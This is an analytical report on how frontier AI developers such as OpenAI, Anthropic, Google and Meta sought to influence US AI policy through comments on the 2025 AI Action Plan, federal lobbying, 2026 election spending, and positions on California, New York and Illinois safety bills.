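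IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organizations. Frontier developers paid more attention than other organizations to infrastructure (including power supplies), deregulation and global engagement, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. The public wrote mainly about artists' livelihoods.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to sort all the comments by outlook, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". They found that the industry mostly wanted light regulation but disagreed on much else, and that Anthropic was almost the only large company to argue for safety rules.

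Some of their categories limit what the sorting can show. They told the model to label any comment about American leadership in a global race as that of a "national security hawk", and many companies predictably received that label. Their "civil society" group includes trade associations and JPMorgan Chase, which blurs the comparison with industry. The close reading is more informative because it quotes what each company asked for.

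In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the comments with the published plan. They used topic modeling, which groups words that tend to appear together, and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals' concerns about how AI affects their lives were less prominent. The method detects shared subjects better than shared positions. For example, an illustrator who wants to stop companies training on copyrighted pictures and a developer who wants to continue will use many of the same words.

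### What four developers asked for

OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in exchange for relief from state bills. The partnership would not have replaced state laws with a binding federal standard, because companies could have declined to join.

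Google and OpenAI also wanted to be free to train models on copyrighted material. Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason for both requests. The law firm Mintz (2025) found that several large technology companies supported training on copyrighted, publicly available material.

The four disagreed most about exports. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips, including agreements with countries where the risk of smuggling was high. It also warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Meta opposed controls on the weights of open models, saying such controls would only weaken American interests. Google wanted export rules that burdened American cloud companies less, and OpenAI wanted to use export policy to spread American AI abroad. Each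 position suited the company's business. For example, Meta was giving away its model weights at the time, while Anthropic was keeping its weights secret.

Anthropic also asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and to make testing compulsory if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. A company worried about a race should want this sort of specific, binding duty. But Anthropic already ran such tests, so the duty would have burdened it less than a rival that did not. Google preferred that developers publish technical reports on their models without revealing trade secrets. It also asked Washington to resist foreign "regulatory checkpoints" on model development, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

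The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. IAPP separately compared it with the comments from 755 organizations. The table compares the developers' requests with IAPP's description of the plan.

| Request | Who made it | What the White House published |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Partly granted. Agencies should consider limiting AI funding for states whose AI rules may hinder its use. Only Congress could go much further. |
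| Allow training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Missing from the plan, though Trump supported the idea in his speech announcing it |
| Tighten chip export controls | Anthropic | Granted in general terms. The plan put more emphasis on export controls than most commenters had. |
| Support open models | Meta | Granted |
| Promote American AI abroad | OpenAI, Meta | Granted, partly through a separate executive order |
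| Keep federal testing of models | Anthropic | Granted in general terms. The plan gave NIST further work on evaluation. |
| Make national security tests compulsory | Anthropic | Not granted |

The plan also left out a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, both of which many organizations had requested. It gave high priority to opposing "woke AI", which few organizations had mentioned.

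### Why a match does not prove influence

The administration had made several of these choices before it read any comments. Trump's January 23, 2025 order calling for the plan already aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the White House had committed early to sparing businesses "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", and that Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

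The companies knew this when they wrote their submissions. OpenAI (2025) opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's order. The companies may have recommended what they knew the White House wanted to hear, in which case the White House influenced them. The two sides could also have reached the same view separately, for example because both were worried about China.

A match between what a company requested and what officials did is better evidence of influence when it goes against what officials already wanted. Suppose officials would grant a request 80% of the time without lobbying and 90% of the time with it. If they grant it after a company lobbies, the chance that the lobbying made the difference is 10 in 90, or about 11%. For a request officials dislike, and would grant 10% of the time without lobbying but 40% of the time with it, that chance is 30 in 40, or 75%. These percentages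 are invented, and the calculation assumes that lobbying never turns officials against a request.

Most of the matches in the table look more like the first case. The administration came into office promising deregulation and American dominance, so it did not need OpenAI or Meta to suggest either. The survival of federal testing is more surprising, given Vance's remark. Anthropic had asked for it, but so had many others. IAPP found that a significant number of organizations wanted NIST to continue its work on AI risk or even become an independent regulator. IFP lists funding for a center like the AI Safety Institute among the common recommendations. Anthropic may have helped persuade the White House, but its submission can't show that the result depended on Anthropic.

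It is just as hard to interpret the absence of a request from the plan. The plan did not include the copyright policy OpenAI and Google wanted, which could mean that their lobbying failed. It also did nothing for the thousands of individuals who had complained about copyright. Developers could keep training their models while the courts decided, so the omission may have suited them well enough. The plan would look the same whether a company had persuaded officials to leave copyright out or officials had simply wanted to avoid a fight.

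Stronger evidence would include early drafts, records of meetings, or wording that appears in one company's submission and then in the plan. The plan would not identify the source of any borrowed wording. On the first page of its submission, OpenAI allows the government to reuse the contents "without attribution", as the White House had asked everyone who commented to do. A researcher could still find a copied sentence by comparing the texts, but not an idea that an executive had suggested over the phone.

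## What lobbying and election spending records show

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as in 2023. Some of their executives and investors have also put tens of millions of dollars into elections, and Anthropic has given $40 million to a political nonprofit. American law makes much of this spending public, so it is easier to study than private meetings, but its effects are still hard to determine.

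### What companies must disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company that lobbies to estimate its total lobbying costs each quarter and name its lobbyists, as OpenAI did in its *Lobbying Report* for the end of 2025. The company must also list the agencies or houses of Congress its lobbyists contacted, but it doesn't have to name individual officials or divide the total by subject. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI in spring 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much Meta spent on lobbying about AI.

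The law also leaves out many activities that influence policy. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. A chief executive who occasionally calls a senator may never be listed as a lobbyist. Testimony and answers to published requests for comment don't count as lobbying contacts, and companies generally don't have to report public relations work. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, OpenAI had 15 outside lobbyists in 2024 but 35 people in its global affairs department, which it expected to grow to 50 by the end of the year.

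States have their own disclosure rules, so the federal figures usually leave out what a company spent fighting a bill in California or New York. Some companies instead use a tax-law definition that includes state lobbying, which makes comparisons less reliable. Trade associations file separately. TechNet reported $440,000 for the second quarter of 2026, but its total does not show what each member wanted.

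The EU's Transparency Register gives less detail about spending than American filings do, but more about meetings. Companies declare their lobbying costs only once a year, in broad bands. Senior European Commission officials may meet only registered lobbyists, and they must publish a list of those meetings. A reader can find out that a company met a particular commissioner about the AI Act, whereas an American filing would name only the agency.

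In US elections, some political nonprofits can keep their donors secret, and even a super PAC's reports to the Federal Election Commission can be hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the largest AI political network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

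### What six companies spent on lobbying

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026, and Tech Oversight, another campaign group, reprints Issue One's figures for the first quarter. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and Raw Story report Issue One's annual totals, and most of the larger companies' 2024 figures can be calculated from those totals.

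OpenAI's totals for 2023 and 2024 come from PowerMap (2026). Anthropic's 2023 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and its 2025 figure from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Axios (2023) gives the larger companies' figures for one quarter of 2023.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Alphabet (Google) | Microsoft | Nvidia |
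|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 5.1 (Q3 only) | 3.0 (Q3 only) | 2.3 (Q3 only) | – |
| 2024 | 1.76 | 0.5 (planned) | – | about 14.8 | about 10.3 | about 0.6 |
| 2025 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 26.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| Q3 2026 | 7.5 with Anthropic and Nvidia, on a broader count | see OpenAI | 5.9 | – | – | see OpenAI |

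A dash marks a period with no comparable figure. The last row combines Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, with a count by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The 23% increase implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts more kinds of spending, so the rise from $4.4 million to $7.5 million does not measure real growth.

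One possible reason for such gaps is double counting. A company's own report should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms. Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier, adds the firms' reports to OpenAI's own and gets about $6.95 million from late 2023 to the end of 2025, while OpenAI's own reports total $5.01 million. Another possible reason is that some totals include more subsidiaries than others. This probably explains why Issue One's 2025 total for Alphabet is $3.5 million higher than the Bloomberg figure cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

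Lobbying spending by frontier AI specialists such as OpenAI and Anthropic has grown quickly from almost nothing, but Meta still spends far more. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of the year. Meta's third-quarter spending has grown more slowly, from $5.1 million in 2023 to $5.8 million in 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million in 2026.

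AI has also become a much more common subject for lobbyists. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of the total, compared with 11% in 2020. Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. These figures would include work for businesses that use AI or want protection from it, as well as for companies that build it.

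Rising lobbying spending is weak evidence of what a company wants, and Anthropic's filings illustrate why. In early 2026 the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) notes that Anthropic's lobbyists raised military procurement and "acceptable use policy". In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's models went offline. Its second-quarter lobbying included export controls and AI safety standards. A company in that position would probably have hired more lobbyists whether it wanted stricter rules, looser rules, or only to restore access to its models.

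### Two election networks

Most of the AI industry's money for the 2026 congressional elections passed through two rival networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes both networks. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First launched some months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. The nonprofit Public First Action is associated with the Public First network.

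Reports often call Leading the Future "OpenAI-linked" and Public First "Anthropic-backed", labels that don't distinguish a company's money from its executives' personal money.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Investor's own | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | Investor's own | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Executive's and wife's own | Leading the Future | Among its largest donors |
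| Anthropic | Company's | Public First Action | $40 million in two gifts |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Executive's own | Public First | $1 million |
| Meta | Company's | Its own super PACs | "Tens of millions" pledged |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that the Brockmans also gave $25 million to a committee supporting Trump. Such a gift might express a personal view or serve the company, and the records don't show which. Officials may not try to distinguish between the two either. If OpenAI's president gives to a campaign, a politician who wants more money has a reason to favor OpenAI.

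Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). However, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC backing a congressional candidate. There is no sign that this was Anthropic's money, but a restricted gift can still help a group's election work indirectly by paying for staff and issue campaigns that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

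Meta has concentrated more on the states. Issue One named two super PACs that Meta promised to fund, one of them for California. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests had spent tens of millions of dollars on California races by the end of October 2026. The federal lobbying table includes none of this money.

### The Alex Bores race

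The candidate was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, which covers part of Manhattan. Both networks treated the decisive contest, the Democratic primary in June, as a test of strength.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending lower, at $21.3 million, and Earle describes a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. The three may have counted different groups or used different end dates. By each count, the side backing Bores spent more, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

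Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not obviously replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. It is also unclear whether the attack advertisements caused Bores's defeat, since voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that the money had made AI a more prominent issue. A losing candidate might be expected to say this, but the industry's later caution gives his argument some support.

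The spending may have mattered more to people who weren't in the race. Sledge says AI donors copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which built a huge fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. Another state legislator might see $8 million in attack ads and decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Spending records can't show this effect, because there is no record of a bill that nobody introduces. They also can't show whether the publicity Bores got encouraged some legislators to sponsor one.

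### The November results

After the New York primary, the networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards.

The network's largest spending in a competitive race was for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan cites a tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", though it had backed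 some of the losing Republicans itself.

Those losses don't show that AI money backfired. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and many Republicans in close races would therefore have lost even without the AI industry's spending. The better-known totals are even less informative about AI because they include crypto. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million, including $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio.

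Win rates can also mislead, by overstating a super PAC's influence. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and four who each have a 50% chance. It can expect to win 21 of the 24 races, or 88%, even if its money doesn't change a single vote. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats would inflate its win rate in the same way.

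AI money also gave opponents an issue to campaign on. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies accountable, including one that attacked a North Carolina candidate for her support from an AI super PAC. The group wants Democrats to campaign on this subject, so its claim that they have "potentially found a winning message" calls for some caution. Still, Sam Altman seems to have reached a similar view of the industry's tactics, saying in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

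### What voters wanted

Polls in 2026 found a lot of hostility to the industry, much of it about data centers. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter rules on political money, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. In a March Pew Research Center survey reported by Fortune (2026), only about a third said data centers did more harm than good for the environment, energy costs and local quality of life. The questions were different, and a person can think data centers are useful and still not want one nearby. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

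The backlash seems to have come from several grievances, some of which SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not address, so these results are not evidence of support for a particular safety law. Someone angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on whether developers should publish a safety framework. Tech Oversight found that the most common themes in the election ads were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Some ads also warned of AI's dangers.

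The distinction may not have mattered much for Leading the Future, though. The group meant its spending to make light regulation a safe position for politicians, but by autumn 2026, candidates who accepted its help risked being associated with data centers, whatever their views on model testing.

### Why the companies say they spend, and what watchdogs think

The companies rarely explain their political spending in detail. When Issue One published its 2025 totals, every company covered either declined to comment or did not respond, according to Raw Story. They do make a policy case. Leading the Future argues for one national set of rules, much as OpenAI did in its advice to the White House. Anthropic presents its donations as support for stronger safeguards. Its lobbyists have also kept agencies informed about its latest models.

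The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center says in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and that this money was meant to drown out other voices and did so. The group wants better disclosure, stronger rules to keep outside spending independent of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen also received seats on a White House AI advisory council. Issue One, another watchdog group, argues that such appointments let the industry rewrite the rules to protect itself.

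The access is real, but the $180 million figure makes the industry look more united than it was, because it combines Anthropic's $40 million with money from people who were funding the opposite side. POGO says that companies' positions vary and that some favor more oversight, though it also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In the Bores race, the side that favored more oversight spent more.

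The size of a company's political spending is weak evidence of how much politics matters to it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $7.7 million an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Its $40 million in gifts therefore cost it roughly five hours' revenue, but spending this small can be worthwhile even if it achieves little. If a favorable law were worth $10 billion to a company, a $40 million gift would pay for itself by raising the chance of that law by 0.4 percentage points. In a House primary, even $8 million is a huge amount of money.

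Anthropic's critics say its support for regulation is a way to make money. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic's spending is consistent with this theory, known as raising rivals' costs, but it is equally consistent with a company that fears a race to cut corners and wants the law to bind everyone. The laws in California and New York largely spare small developers but apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which provisions Anthropic's lobbyists asked for, and the disclosure form doesn't require them to report that.

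## Words and positions compared: California, New York and Illinois

A company can say for years that it favors regulation without saying which regulation. That gets harder once there is a bill, because a company that writes to legislators has to say whether it supports the text and, usually, what it would change. Fights over state bills between 2024 and 2026 produced enough letters and testimony to compare with the companies' general statements and with the laws that followed. This record can show whether a company was consistent, but it is much weaker evidence of motive, because a developer afraid of its own models might sign the same letter as one afraid of its competitors.

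### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, went further than any state law on frontier models since. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers could not have started training without a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and they would have had to hire an outside auditor. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check whether a customer meant to train such a model.

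Under the bill, a developer whose model did serious harm, or was about to, could face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill's requirements were "not onerous".

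### What the developers said about it

Anthropic answered in two letters. In July, Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all of its changes. It wanted a law because, it wrote, private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it objected to letting the state enforce detailed safety standards before anyone had been harmed, arguing that the field was too new for officials to know which standards would work. Under its alternative, each company would publish its own safety plan, and the state could penalize companies that lied about their plans or ignored them. If a catastrophe followed, a court could count a poor plan against the company, even if someone else had misused the model.

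Legislators made some of these changes in August. Others turned up a year later in SB 53, the law that California eventually adopted.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the new state agency for frontier models | Dropped, but another agency took over some of its powers | No such agency |
| Before any harm, enforce little beyond honesty about safety plans | Partly. The attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill | Mostly. Fines cover missing or broken plans, misleading statements and unreported incidents |
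| Let the quality of the plan affect liability after a catastrophe | Yes | No liability rule |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | No | No such checks |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No | 15 days |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No | Contractors left out |

On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but the company was "not certain of this". This was consistent with the July letter, in which Anthropic had promised support only if every amendment was accepted. The August letter was little help to Wiener, because a governor could quote it to justify either signing or vetoing the bill.

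OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company supported the goal of developing frontier models safely, but argued that biological and nuclear risks are national security matters for the federal government, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was a little unfair, because Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols against weapons risks. But he suggested no amendments, and rewording the bill could not have resolved his objection to California acting at all.

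Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported instead. As he described them, they would formally back the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and fund education about AI. None of these measures would impose duties like SB 1047's on developers. Fifteen months earlier, Sam Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could license powerful models. OpenAI still preferred federal rules, but the ones it could point to were much weaker than what Altman had proposed.

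Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, said California should probably pass it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions because it ignored how people would use a model. But he rejected the argument OpenAI had emphasized most in opposing the bill, that California had no role in national security matters.

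### SB 53, a law about disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. The group's report came out in June 2025, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on its advice about transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, its liability rule and its checks on cloud customers.

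Opponents also changed their arguments. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator and trade groups warned that liability would crush small companies. In 2025 they complained, mostly in private, of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and conflicting state laws, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. Their new objections to a milder bill may be a sign that they would oppose any version, but a disclosure law does raise different problems from a liability law.

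SB 53 became narrower still on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.
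- They made assessments of risks from a company's internal use of its models confidential.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, days after the last of these amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. The final text closely resembles what Anthropic had requested in 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. This similarity doesn't prove that Anthropic's requests led to these terms, since the committee presents the exclusion of contractors, for example, as a concession to opponents.

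SB 53 also lacks the kind of incentive Anthropic had called essential alongside transparency rules, such as liability, insurance rules or private regulators. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. Under SB 53, California can punish a developer for breaking its own plan, but not for writing a weak one. Anthropic may have decided that getting part of what it wanted was better than another veto.

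OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025, its head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had already done both. A company with several regulators has a legitimate reason to want one set of paperwork, but neither arrangement required everything that SB 53 does. The legislature granted a stricter version of the request. California's emergency office may accept federal rules in place of the state's, but only if they are at least as strict and deal with catastrophic risk, so a voluntary testing agreement wouldn't qualify.

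Meta did not endorse SB 53 either, though it called the bill a step towards balanced regulation. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, opposed it. Two other trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said they would oppose it unless it was amended further.

Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025. Like SB 1047, it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the feature he had criticized in his veto message. He may have cared more about how heavy the duties were than that message suggested, or his working group may have changed his mind.

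### How New York's RAISE Act lost its stricter parts

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with language copied from SB 53, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. Her proposal removed both the ban on releasing dangerous models and the higher penalties. The law she signed that month, as later amended, sets penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

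An early version also required outside audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes their removal to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* also blames industry opposition. Neither names a company, so the removal is hard to pin on any one developer. Hochul's rewrite is easier to trace, but she could have copied California's law to please the industry, to spare companies from conflicting duties, or both.

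OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it. In April 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's collaboration with lawmakers in California and New York as evidence that it supports transparency. That is a generous account of its work on California's SB 53, where its main public contribution was to ask for another way to comply, though it may have been more helpful in private. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a super PAC network that OpenAI's president helped to fund, was spending millions against the RAISE Act's sponsor.

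### Opposite sides in Illinois

In spring 2026 Illinois had two bills on what should happen after an AI catastrophe, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed different ones.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes SB 3444, the Illinois bill OpenAI favored. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability when a model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage, including through a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety plan and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. According to PPC Land, a developer could sometimes skip the plan for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

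Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that carelessly forgot to run an important test could normally lose a negligence suit, but under SB 3444 the victims would have had to show something closer to the developer knowing about the danger and going ahead anyway. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind. The bill would also have protected developers only in the largest disasters, so a developer could have been sued over an accident that killed ten people but not over one that killed a thousand.

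Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company supported SB 3261, which required public safety plans and incident reports. At that stage, SB 3261 also made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

OpenAI had testified for SB 3444, and the sponsor called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". An OpenAI spokesperson said in April that the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had wanted the bill to help align state and national standards, and had been "silent" on the shield. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Lehane called the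 company's blanket support an oversight.

That is possible, since lobbyists sometimes support a bill for one clause and neglect the rest. But the shield was the main thing SB 3444 offered, and the April statement praised the bill's approach without excluding the shield. OpenAI changed its position only after heavy criticism.

It then joined Anthropic in supporting the other bill, which by then had been renumbered SB 315 and included annual audits. According to the Illinois radio station Rewind 93.5, legislators addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who may act as an auditor, what an audit covers and how to protect proprietary information. They also delayed the start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the bill.

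The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously in late May, over the objections of several trade groups, one of them backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* notes that the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future supported the bill only after it had passed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). From January 1, 2028, large developers will have to pay for an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires this.

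### Rival ballot measures on child safety

OpenAI also moved from rival to partner in a California dispute over children and chatbots. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a child safety bill sponsored by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families about media and technology. The next month the group's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative with similar protections. In December OpenAI filed its own, which, according to Transformer, was probably meant to compete with Steyer's stricter proposal.

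A competing measure can confuse voters, and it can also override another measure that passes. If Californians approve two measures that conflict, the one with more yes votes prevails. A strict measure with 55% of the vote would lose to a milder one with 58%, even though a majority approved each.

In January 2026 the two sides agreed on a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Several other advocacy groups protested that it would protect AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. By February the partners had put it on hold and turned to the legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to a coalition for that campaign and, as of April, was its only funder. Some of the child safety groups invited to join said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew. Compromising with Common Sense Media was reasonable, but recruiting allies without telling them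 who was paying is harder to defend.

On August 28 OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it strongly supported SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the bill's authors, had also written the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. In September OpenAI publicly endorsed SB 1119 and three other California bills, on independent safety assessments (SB 813), standards for AI auditors (AB 1405) and protection against AI-assisted biological threats (AB 1864) (Forkast, 2026).

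### Who backed what

| Bill or measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave a hedged approval | Raised concerns | Raised concerns |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Asked for another way to comply; no endorsement | Supported | – | Mild approval; no endorsement |
| RAISE Act as signed (New York, 2025) | Supported | Supported | – | – |
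| SB 3444, liability shield (Illinois, 2026) | Supported, then disowned the shield | Opposed | – | – |
| SB 315, audits (Illinois, 2026) | Supported from May | Supported; sought amendments | – | – |
| Child safety ballot measures (California, 2025–26) | Filed a rival, then a joint measure | – | – | – |
| SB 1119, child safety (California, 2026) | Supported | – | – | – |

A dash means the company has no known public position. That doesn't make it neutral, since a company can stay silent while its trade association opposes a bill.

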